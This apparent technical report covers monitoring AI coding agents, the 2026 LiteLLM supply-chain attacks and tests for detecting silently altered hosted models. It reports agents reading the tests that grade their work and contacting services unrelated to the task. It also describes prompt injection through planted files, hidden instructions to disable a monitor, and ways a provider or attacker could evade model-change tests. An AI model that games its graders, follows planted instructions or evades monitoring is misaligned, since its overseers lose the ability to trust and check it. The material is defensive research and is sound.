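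The researchers tried this on the scheduler attack and on an attack that spanned two sessions. In the second, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for standing guidance, and an agent in a later session followed it. *AgentLoupe* linked the two sessions through the file, which the OpenTelemetry query for the support-ticket attack could not do.

Marks can spread too far. If an agent adds one line to a shared log, every program that reads the log picks up the mark and passes it to the files it writes. Soon much of what is on the machine may appear to come from the agent. *AgentLoupe* limits the spread by starting over with each prompt, keeping only a reference to the earlier number, and by letting operators set an expiry time. Its designers have not yet measured how often the marks are wrong or missing. *Agent-Warden* deliberately marks too much,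 giving a process its child's mark even if the process never uses the child's results.

### What the recording costs

The *AgentSight* and *AgentLoupe* papers both timed Claude Code on three similar jobs, with and without the recorder. *AgentSight* ran each job three times, while *AgentLoupe* ran each five times and tested both tools. The table shows how much longer the jobs took with recording on.

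| Job | *AgentSight*, first test | *AgentSight*, second test | *AgentLoupe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

*AgentSight*'s average was 2.9% in both tests, although the figures for each job differed. The tests used different machines and repositories, but much of the disagreement is probably chance, because there were so few runs and an agent rarely takes the same time twice. *AgentSpy*, which describes a third tool, ran each of twelve tasks ten times with recording and ten times without. The standard deviation among repeated runs was between 7% and 85% of the median time. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the median run was faster with recording on, which can only be chance. The paper calculates that confirming differences of the size it observed would take between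 30 and 18,200 runs per condition.

A fixed workload gives cleaner figures. *Agent-Warden*'s developers replaced the agent with a script that repeated the same process and file operations 1,000 times. The tool's two versions had overheads of 0.2% and 1.1% on a fast desktop processor, and both had 3.5% on a slower one. Recording therefore adds little overhead, though it adds more for work that makes many system calls. For example, *AgentLoupe* had a 7.7% overhead on compiling, which fell to about zero when its developers switched off the labels.

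### AgentSpy: fixed rules instead of a reviewing model

*AgentSight* and *AgentLoupe* both use a reviewing model to judge the records. *AgentSpy* argues that such a model may give different answers about the same record, overlook details or be misled by text that an attacker planted. It instead applies fixed rules, so the same record always produces the same result, and each alert identifies the rule and the system call that triggered it. *AgentSpy* runs the agent inside an isolated virtual machine, so people can use it to examine an agent or its add-ons before wider use. *AgentSight* records an agent on the machine where it normally works.

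The design separates prohibitions from obligations. A prohibition is something an agent must never do, such as reading a private key, and the tool can raise an alert as soon as it happens. An obligation is something a run should include, such as consulting the guidance that developers supplied for the task. Nobody can confirm an omission until the run ends, and there may be several acceptable ways to do the job, so the tool calculates a score and leaves the judgement to a person. Both checks are needed because an agent that ignores its guidance may break no prohibition, while one that follows malicious guidance meets its obligation and does harm.

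To help people judge obligations, *AgentSpy* counts the commands, files and outside hosts in each run and compares repeated runs of the same task. For hosts, it calculates the share *p* of connections that went to each host *r* in runs *a* and *b*, and then their similarity:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = Σ min(*p*ₐ(*r*), *p*_b(*r*)) / Σ max(*p*ₐ(*r*), *p*_b(*r*))

Suppose one run sends 90% of its connections to a library catalogue and 10% to a search engine, while another sends 60% and 40%. The similarity is (0.6 + 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.54. Two runs with the same proportions score 1, and two with no hosts in common score 0. The tool does the same for commands and files and averages the three results. A low score suggests one of the runs deserves a closer look.

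The researchers ran each of three models three times on each of 77 tasks. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the tests that check the final result. Two of the researchers read the reports on these 88 and found activity unrelated to the task, which the tests had missed, in 16 of them, or 18%. In eight, the agent had contacted outside services that the task didn't call for, and in six, all with the same model, it had read the tests that would grade its work. The 18% is based on the two readers' judgement of the tool's records rather than a count of automatic alerts, although they disagreed on only one of the 88. It also overstates how common the behaviour is, because a combination counted if even one of its three runs included such activity.

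To test prohibitions, the team chose five attacks from different categories, each hidden in an add-on for the agent. It ran each attack five times and each task five times without the malicious instruction, for 50 runs in total. The agent carried out the attack in 18 runs, and *AgentSpy* flagged 14 of them. It detected every attack that stole data, destroyed data, disrupted a service or installed malicious software. The four it missed were all backdoors, in which the script changed a setting inside the project folder. The rules allow edits there, and the change caused no network traffic during the run.

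Of the 50 runs, 32 contained no attack behaviour, and none of these raised a false alarm. That is too few runs to rule out a true false-alarm rate of 9%. They also repeated the same five tasks, so they cover little of what agents do in ordinary use.

### Choosing between rules and reviewing models

Fixed rules suit actions that are almost never acceptable, but many instructions are too vague to become rules in advance. For *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), who include several of *AgentSight*'s creators, studied the instructions for agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,127 that software could in principle check from files and system activity. Only 26% of these specified every command and path a rule would need. "Never push to main directly" is specific enough, but a rule for "run the full test suite before committing" has to name the command that runs the tests, which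 differs between projects. Most of the 1,127 instructions concern programming practice, so the share that are specific enough may be higher for security rules. *ActPlane* has the agent write the missing rules and enforces them in the kernel, but the agent can't weaken rules that the operator loaded before it started.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a tool that combines the two approaches. Argus has a model list the files and hosts in the user's typed request, along with what the user allows the agent to do to each. Ordinary code then discards any that don't appear word for word in the request. The kernel lets the agent use the rest, as well as its project folder and a list of approved hosts. If the agent tries to send data elsewhere or change other files, Argus pauses the action until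 a reviewing model decides whether the task requires it. If the model decides it doesn't, Argus stops only that command, and the agent can try another way.

The reviewing model in Argus receives a short structured record of the agent's action, without the agent's conversation, and is told to treat any command inside the record as evidence of an attack. This reduces its exposure to prompt injection but doesn't remove it, because attackers can still influence file names and command arguments.

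Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. They ran each scenario five times per model and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

| Model running the agent | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | Attacks that succeeded with Argus | Harmless scenarios with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
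| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

Argus's results varied widely by type of attack, which the averages don't show. With GPT-5.1, it stopped every attack that tried to make the agent run the attacker's commands, but only 20% of those that used search results to get the agent to send out information. Files, searches and web requests are part of the agent's normal work, so the fixed checks have little evidence to use and the reviewing model has to decide. False alarms also varied between models, even though Argus's settings stayed the same. With GLM-5.2, Argus raised a false alarm in every harmless scenario that involved web pages. A company that changes the model behind its agent should therefore test its monitor again.

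These results support using fixed rules for the few actions that no task should need, because an operator can safely block those at once. For other actions, a person or a reviewing model has to judge whether the action fits the request. These tests are all too small to show how often reviewing models would be wrong in everyday use.

### What the kernel can't record

All of these tools need access to the machine where the agent runs. When a provider hosts the agent on its own servers, the customer can't load anything into the kernel and has to rely on the provider's logs.

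Remote tools cause a similar problem. If the support agent opens customer files through another company's MCP server, a recorder on the agent's machine can capture the request and the reply but not what the server did in between. The server's owner would also need a recorder, and the two sets of records would need a shared identifier such as `traceparent`. According to eunomia-bpf, *AgentSight* can export the model calls it captures as OpenTelemetry spans, so a company can store them alongside its harness traces.

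Some actions on the agent's own machine are also hard to interpret. When an agent operates a web browser, clicking "approve payment" and clicking "next page" may both appear as encrypted messages from the same program. Kashyap and colleagues leave browser agents to future work. They also leave out systems of agents that run as separate programs and exchange messages, because Argus follows only one group of processes.

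Loading eBPF programs requires administrator rights, and a recorder inside a container (an isolated package of software) needs privileged access to the host machine. The method works only on Linux for now. On macOS and Windows, *AgentSight* reads the session files that agents save about themselves, and it does the same for the code editor Cursor on any system. These files are useful for finding wasted time, but they are not independent evidence. Many developers run coding agents on macOS or Windows laptops, so they lose the main advantage of recording from the kernel.

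An agent with administrator rights could switch the recorder off. Argus runs under a separate account that the agent can't control. In 60 tests, 15 for each model, hidden instructions told the agent to shut Argus down, and none of these attacks succeeded.

The recordings need protection because they contain prompts, replies and web headers, which often include access keys. By default, *AgentSight* saves them in the folder where someone starts the recording, which is often the project folder the agent is editing. An agent that can edit the folder can usually delete the recordings, so an operator who wants them as evidence should send them to another machine as they arrive.

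## Code: the poisoned LiteLLM package of March 2026

An attacker can also reach an agent through its dependencies, because anyone who can alter a package can run code on every machine that installs it. In March 2026 attackers did this to LiteLLM, an open-source Python library that lets a program call more than 100 language models in a common format. LiteLLM was downloaded 114 million times in the thirty days to 5 December 2026, including downloads by automated builds, according to pepy.tech, which tracks Python packages.

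Many companies run LiteLLM as a proxy, a server that passes requests from their programs to the model providers. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of a later attack, points out that the proxy keeps the providers' access keys in one database. An intruder who takes over the server gets the keys to every model account the company uses through it. Keys can also leak through telemetry. In an incident report dated 18 March 2026, LiteLLM described a bug that could write access keys in plain text to its logs and to OpenTelemetry traces.

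### How the attack happened and who noticed

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its releases. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) reports that they had already stolen a key from Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, and that Aqua's attempt to replace its keys was incomplete. LiteLLM's build did not pin Trivy to an exact version, so it downloaded a poisoned one. The scanner then stole the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the public index from which programmers download Python packages.

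On 24 March the attackers used the token to upload LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, encrypted them and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain that did not belong to LiteLLM. In version 1.82.7 the code was in an existing proxy file. Version 1.82.8 also had a new startup file, which Python runs whenever it starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM.

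Callum McMahon, an engineer at the research company FutureSearch, noticed the attack because a computer froze while he was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor. The plugin had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The malicious code started a second Python process, which ran the startup file again and started a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) calls this a bug in the malware. Without the bug, the attack would probably have lasted longer. Willison (2026) relates that McMahon investigated with the help of Claude, which confirmed that a fresh download contained the same file.

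Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. It also puts the first user report 1 hour 19 minutes after upload, which would be later than the quarantine in the other two accounts. PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine, so its figures are safer to use when deciding which machines to check.

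### Which records would have shown the attack

LiteLLM was compromised again on 21 October 2026, after it had tightened its release process. An attacker took over its GitHub organisation, where it keeps its source code, and pointed the official release pipeline at a malicious copy. The pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0. Comparing the two attacks shows which checks' effectiveness depends on how the attacker gets in.

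| Stage | Record to check | March | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Releases and tags (version labels) in the source code | No matching release | A matching tag, but different contents |
| Signing | Evidence of which pipeline built the package | The upload bypassed the pipeline | The official pipeline built and signed it |
| Installation | Files in the package | One new startup file, in 1.82.8 only | Three new files |
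| Start of Python | Processes and their parents | An extra Python process | A background process on Linux and macOS |
| Theft | Outgoing connections | `models.litellm.cloud` | `www.litellm.dev` |

In March, a program that compared new PyPI releases with LiteLLM's GitHub page could have raised an alarm within minutes. PyPI also recommends Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones and lets users check whether a release came from the usual workflow. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers after the March attack, but the system could not have exposed the October release, which came from the usual workflow.

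Comparing a package's contents with its source code works in both cases but requires care. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, checked every file in the October source archive against LiteLLM's public code. The tag for 1.107.0 pointed to code with the version number 1.108.0, and the archive most closely matched a later change. Five files had been edited, but four of those edits also appear in LiteLLM's legitimate releases. A rule requiring an exact match would therefore have flagged legitimate releases too, and staff would soon have ignored it. The better evidence was that the installable package listed three files that were not in any public version of the code.

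Checking file names alone would not have caught version 1.82.7, because the attackers changed an existing file. Detecting that change requires comparing checksums, which are short codes that are computed from a file's contents and change whenever the contents do.

A recorder in the victim's operating system could have captured the extra process and linked it to Python, but this alone is weak evidence because many programs ordinarily start a second Python process. The connection to an unfamiliar address is stronger evidence. Both addresses resembled LiteLLM's own, which might fool a person skimming a log but not a program that compares exact names. The October malware also fetched its control server's address from a file on GitHub, a request that would be hard to distinguish from normal traffic because most build machines contact GitHub all day.

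LiteLLM's own records contained earlier warnings. In *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, Zanki (2026) found that the attacker had run jobs in LiteLLM's GitHub repository to steal its secrets well before the release. LiteLLM's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), describes how the attacker used several engineers' accounts to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log. But to redirect the pipeline, the attacker had to use the organisation owner's token to switch off restrictions on the release repository. An alert on that change could have warned staff before the package was available to users.

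Staff learned of the release about 80 minutes after it was published. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials could reach (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). A company that learned of the attack the next morning would have replaced its keys too late to prevent this.

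### Egress baselines and the tj-actions compromise

A year before the LiteLLM attack, an unexpected network connection exposed a similar compromise. Many GitHub projects build and test their software with reusable steps called actions. In March 2025, attackers altered the action `tj-actions/changed-files`, which more than 23,000 repositories used to list the files a change affects. They moved its existing version tags to malicious code, so projects that specified one of those tags received the attackers' code instead.

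On 14 March 2025, StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for build jobs, noticed that jobs using the action were contacting a host outside their egress baseline, the record of where a system normally sends traffic. The host was `gist.githubusercontent.com`, where GitHub users share snippets of code. The action was downloading a script that searched the build machine's memory for secrets and printed them in the build log, which anyone could read if the project was public.

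The baseline revealed the download but not the theft, because the secrets left through the log, which required no connection to the attackers. It caught the download only because it listed exact host names. Builds often fetch files from other addresses ending in `githubusercontent.com`, so a company that had approved the whole domain would have seen nothing unusual.

To build such a baseline, an operator records the hosts that each job contacts over a period of normal work. Suppose a company does this for 200 builds of its support-triage agent:

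| Host | Purpose | Builds that contacted it |
|---|---|---|
| `github.com` | Source code | 200 |
| `pypi.org` | Package index | 200 |
| `files.pythonhosted.org` | Package files | 200 |
| `api.example-model.com` | Tests that call a model | 140 |
| `data.example.org` | Test data | 1 |

Someone should check the last host before approving it, because an attack during the recording period would otherwise become part of the baseline. The company then raises an alert whenever a build contacts a host not on the list. If the poisoned LiteLLM had run in one of these builds, it would have triggered an alert when it contacted `models.litellm.cloud`.

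The same table gives an estimate of the false alarms. If *T* is the number of builds and *Q*₁ the number of hosts that appeared in exactly one of them, then

expected new hosts in the next build ≈ *Q*₁ / *T*

Ecologists use this kind of estimate to judge how many species a survey has missed. If many hosts have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared yet. Here the estimate is 1/200, or 0.005 per build. At 100 builds a day, the company would get a false alarm about every two days, which one person can easily investigate.

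Coding agents that install packages freely are much harder to cover. Suppose 200 of their runs contact 120 hosts that appear only once. The estimate is 0.6 new hosts per run, so 1,000 runs could produce up to 600 false alarms on the first day. The number would fall as the company approved more hosts, but every approval gives an attacker another place to send data.

Nearly all package downloads come from the same two PyPI hosts, so they don't cause these alarms, and downloading the poisoned LiteLLM would have looked normal. New hosts appear when an installed package fetches something else, such as a web browser or a model, or when the agent reads documentation. One remedy is to split each run into two stages. During installation the agent can reach only the package index, and afterwards only the hosts its task needs. A gateway can enforce both limits by blocking all other connections.

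PyPI recommends another precaution, a "dependency cooldown", which makes the installer refuse packages published less than, for example, three days ago. This would have kept out all three malicious LiteLLM versions, since PyPI withdrew them within hours. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so operators need a way to make exceptions.

Baselines should also cover things that stop happening. In June 2026 a routine LiteLLM update switched off FutureSearch's usage billing for six and a half days. The company had many alerts for runaway spending but none for spending that dropped to zero, and an engineer found the fault by accident. An attacker who disables a security scan or a log would also cause an expected activity to stop.

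### Bills of materials

When news of a poisoned package breaks, a company needs to know whether it has that package and where. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, usually with their versions, suppliers and dependencies. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also describe models and datasets, and people often call the result an AI bill of materials. For an agent, a useful inventory would cover at least the following:

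| Component | What to record |
|---|---|
| Packages | Exact version, checksum, and which other package required it |
| Build actions | The identifier of the exact code, since attackers can move a tag |
| Models | Provider and version, with a checksum if the company holds the weights |
| Tool servers | Version or address, permissions, and the text that describes each tool to the model |
| Skills (folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when needed) | Source and checksum of every file |
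| Agent configuration, such as `AGENTS.md` | Contents, last change and who approved it |

Tool descriptions, instructions and configuration files need the same treatment as code because they change what the agent does. A remote tool server can change its tool descriptions without any change on the customer's side, so an operator should compare them with the approved text at each connection. Instructions and configuration files belong in version control, where each change has an author and a reviewer.

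Configuration files can also contain secrets. The October attack began with a coding agent's configuration file, which LiteLLM staff had put in a public repository in May. The file contained the master key to the company's agent platform. The staff quickly removed it and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. Aqua had also left a key in place before the March attack. Both compromises might have failed if the companies had kept a complete list of exposed keys and confirmed that each one no longer worked.

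An accurate inventory can quickly show whether a project uses a poisoned package. In May 2026 attackers poisoned more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including one from the model developer Mistral. LiteLLM could tell its users that they were safe because it called Mistral's service directly and did not install the package.

A bill of materials is less useful for discovering an attack. An entry for "litellm 1.107.0" would have looked legitimate on the morning of 21 October. An inventory made from the source archive would also have omitted the three malicious files, which were only in the installable packages.

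### How complete the inventories are

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 exposed large gaps between what projects' files specified and the code that ran. In the tj-actions case, a build file might name version 35 of the action, but the version number no longer identified the code that ran. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations in March 2026 were unpinned, so their requirements lists did not determine which version was installed.

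Indirect dependencies make the problem worse, because a company using a package that depends on LiteLLM might never have listed LiteLLM itself. FutureSearch found 2,337 such packages on PyPI, and 2,054 of them (88%) accepted the malicious versions. These figures describe how packages declare their dependencies, not how many companies keep good inventories. McMahon's copy of LiteLLM came with an editor plugin, which an inventory of the company's own products would probably not include.

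In August 2026 the security company CloudSEK published a list of more than 2,500 organisations whose credentials the March attack may have exposed. It compiled the list from stolen data, part of which the attackers had left in public repositories, not from the victims' own monitoring. News reports also mention 434,000 build pipelines, although paddo found that some sources use the same number for stolen files. PyPI counted about 119,000 downloads, so the number more plausibly refers to files, unless many pipelines used cached copies or CloudSEK included other packages from the same campaign.

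Installers normally print the version they install, so paddo overstates the problem in saying that an affected build left nothing in the logs to find later. LiteLLM's notice included a user's scripts for searching old build logs for the two bad versions. But GitHub deletes build logs after 90 days by default, so under that setting the logs from the attack were gone when CloudSEK published its findings 140 days after it.

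The GitHub script could also falsely reassure its users in two ways. It reports no match for a job if it can't retrieve the log, including when the log has been deleted. By default, it only checks jobs up to 12:44 UTC, but the quarantine came at about 13:11, according to PyPI's figures. A company would do better to save the resolved list of packages from every build, with checksums, for at least a year.

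### Code that agents write

An inventory of outside packages doesn't cover the code that a company's own agents write. Git, which most programmers use to track changes, records an author for every commit, or saved change. Some coding agents also name themselves as co-author in a line of the commit message. Anyone can delete or forge that line, and it doesn't identify the run that produced the code.

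The record would be stronger if each agent had its own account and signing key, and if each commit included the trace identifier of the run that made it. If a company's agents made 400 commits in a week, and its security team learned that a run behind three of them had read a web page with hidden instructions, the team could find those three and review them first. It could also require a person to approve agents' changes to sensitive files, or find everything a faulty model version had written.

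LiteLLM's experimental agent platform, in which agents proposed changes to code on GitHub, did not give the agents a separate account. It used the token of the organisation's owner. Wang states that this was not a service account token and that its permissions had not been reduced. Changes by the agents, the owner and an intruder could therefore all appear under the same name, and the intruder who took the token gained control of every repository. A separate account with narrow permissions would have limited the damage and made the record clearer.

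Authorship records can't show whether code is safe, and they are less precise when a person edits an agent's work or pastes it from a chat window. A stolen key lets an attacker sign as its owner. In October the attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it, so the log showed two authorised people following the normal procedure.

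## Models: Anthropic's degraded responses of 2025

A company that calls a model over the internet can pin every package it installs and still see the model's behaviour change from one day to the next, because the model runs on the provider's machines. In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve Claude, none of them caused by an attack.

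| Fault | Models affected | Began | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fix released from 4 September | Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| Faulty choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus 3) | The most probable token sometimes dropped out |

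The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more of them to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-ups to a misrouted request usually went to the same wrong server. The problem was much rarer for customers who bought Claude through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected by the other two faults.

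The third fault affected how the serving software chose tokens. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one of the likelier tokens at random. On one type of chip, parts of this calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision and could give different results for which token was most probable, so that token was sometimes dropped. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a second bug, in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

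### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and releases it to a small group first. These checks did not detect the problems users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can still end in a correct answer. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

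Noise can easily hide a fault of this size, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly but only 70% when a request goes to the wrong server, and an evaluation sends 1,000 questions to the live service. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.008 × 10 = 0.08 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points. The evaluation would need about a million questions before the drop was twice the size of the noise. Even in the worst hour, the drop would be only 1.6 points.

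Testing each group of servers separately would stop good results from one group from diluting bad results from another. A simpler signal of the routing fault was the number of short requests arriving at the long-input servers. That number should have been close to zero, and it would have jumped on 5 August whatever the quality of the answers. A customer's own traces would not have revealed this fault, because the model's name was correct throughout.

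Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began, because complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The complaints were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Engineers also could not freely read the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic holds every prompt and response, but its engineers may see few of them in practice, because privacy controls limit how and when staff can access conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback.

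Some checks don't require anyone to read a conversation. After the second fault, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. A program could run a similar check on live traffic and report only a count. Anthropic also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy.

The case matters for security because a swapped or altered model would look much the same in the records, with requests succeeding and some answers changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) warns that an insider, a bad update or a compromised supplier could put a backdoored model into service. It cites three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's model Grok ran on the social network X with modified standing instructions. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees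 and one on a bad update. A careful attacker would avoid the obvious nonsense that made Claude's users complain, so a provider that relies on complaints would probably take longer to notice a deliberate change than an accidental one.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Customers can test a model for changes from outside, but one different answer does not prove that the model changed, because models choose their words partly at random. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares samples of many answers. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted reference, which can be a copy of the published weights or the same service at an earlier date. A two-sample test then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

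The test measures the difference with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a single prompt, let *P* be the reference's distribution of answers and *Q* the service's:

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

Here *y* and *y*′ are two answers from *P*, *z* and *z*′ are two answers from *Q*, E is the average, and *k* measures how similar two answers are. If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple score, the number of positions at which both answers have the same token.

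For example, suppose each side gives three answers of three words, and each word is one token:

| Reference | Service |
|---|---|
| the old bridge | a new road |
| the old road | a new road |
| the new bridge | a new bridge |

The three pairs within the reference sample match in 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 1.67. The pairs within the service's sample match in 3, 2 and 2, an average of 2.33. The nine pairs with one answer from each sample have 7 matches in total, an average of 0.78. The estimate is therefore 1.67 + 2.33 − 2 × 0.78 = 2.44.

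To judge whether 2.44 is large, the tester can pool the six answers, divide them into two groups of three in every possible way and repeat the calculation for each. Of the ten possible divisions, the real one gives the highest value. But even if the model were unchanged, the real division would give the highest value one time in ten by chance. That is too often to justify an alarm, so the test needs more answers.

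Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 25 prompts, an average of ten answers per prompt, and a false alarm rate set at 5%. The test detected a median of 77.4% of changes. The changes included watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The test detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) more than half the time, even when the new examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A tester therefore doesn't have to guess which subject an attacker's training data covered.

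Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, or service addresses, where nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as an entirely different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A provider may have quantised the model or set it up incorrectly, so a difference doesn't prove bad faith, but only two of the companies had disclosed changes that would affect the output. Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper declares this interest and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

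Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, later tried the test on quantised versions of smaller models. In most cases the test detected them about 5% of the time, no better than the false alarm rate. They also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different serving software, so a tester who uses a local copy as the reference could get an alarm when nobody has changed the weights. Comparing a service with its own past avoids some of this problem, although the provider may update its software too.

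Changes that affect only some requests are especially hard to detect. If a share *ε* of requests goes to a different model *R* and the rest go to the right one, the formula gives

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = *ε*² × MMD(*P*, *R*)

In the worst hour of Anthropic's routing fault, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the measured difference would be 2.6% of what it would be if every request were misrouted. At 0.8% of requests, it would be 0.006%, which no affordable sample could detect. Sticky routing, which tends to keep a user's requests on the same server, might have changed the outcome for an individual tester, since either most of their test prompts or none of them could have gone to a wrong server.

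### Cheaper tests for continuous use

A test that runs all year has to be cheap. Chauvin and colleagues calculate that sending 25 prompts once an hour for Gao's test would cost $146 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Their own method costs $0.14. It sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities, or logprobs, that some services return for the most likely tokens. These are the logarithms of the probabilities the service uses to pick the token, so one reply contains much more information than the chosen token alone.

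The logprobs vary slightly even if nothing has changed, because other customers' requests and differences in hardware affect the arithmetic. The method therefore averages them over repeated queries. If *a*ᵢ is the average for token *i* in the earlier sample, *b*ᵢ is the average in the later one and *n* is the number of tokens, the test statistic is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models, many with only tiny changes. Their method scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for Gao's test. Their method could also detect a single step of fine-tuning. However, all the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and changes the weights much less. An attacker could therefore use LoRA to avoid detection.

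Chauvin and colleagues also queried 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's results with the previous day's and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights. They asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, so nobody outside these companies knows how many of the changes were real or what caused them.

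Continuous testing also needs a stricter threshold than a single audit. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run once a day, produces about 18 false alarms a year for each endpoint, or about 3,400 for 189 endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This threshold avoids most false alarms but misses small changes, so the sensitivity they measured in the laboratory does not apply to the field study.

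Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detects model changes without them. Its method searches for prompts on which a model alternates between two next tokens, even on the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. A small change to the model usually makes one of the two tokens dominate. If the answers go from an even split to all the same, half of the probability has moved, which is the threshold the method uses. The researchers found suitable prompts for 53 of 93 endpoints and identified 8 persistent changes in 23 days.

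| Test | What the service must return | Queries | Cost of a year's hourly queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text | 25 prompts, about 10 answers each from the reference and the service | $146 |
| Chauvin and colleagues | Logprobs | 1 prompt, 24 answers before and 24 after | $0.14 |
| *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* | Text | 5 prompts, 50 answers each as a reference and 3 per check | $0.52 |

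The last figure assumes cheaper models than the other two, so the gap between it and the logprob method is larger than it looks. All three amounts are small for a company that depends on a model.

A tester who has the model's weights can run most of the test on a local copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the copy. The test ranks the service's answer among the copy's answers, using the local model's probabilities. If the models match, the ranks are spread evenly over many prompts.

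A dishonest provider, or an attacker who controls its servers, could recognise the test queries and send only those to the original model. A single letter sent every hour is easy to recognise, but varying the prompts and mixing them with ordinary traffic would make the tests harder to spot. The tests also can't distinguish a backdoor from a software update, so an alarm should lead to a closer investigation. They detect only changes since the reference, so they would miss a backdoor that was there from the start.

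### Checking the model file

Companies that download a model and run it themselves can check the files directly. The publisher lists a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same value. Before loading the model, the operator recalculates each hash and compares it with the listed value. A digital signature on the list shows that it came from someone with the publisher's private key. Without a signature, an attacker who took over the download page could replace both the model and the hashes without being detected by this check.

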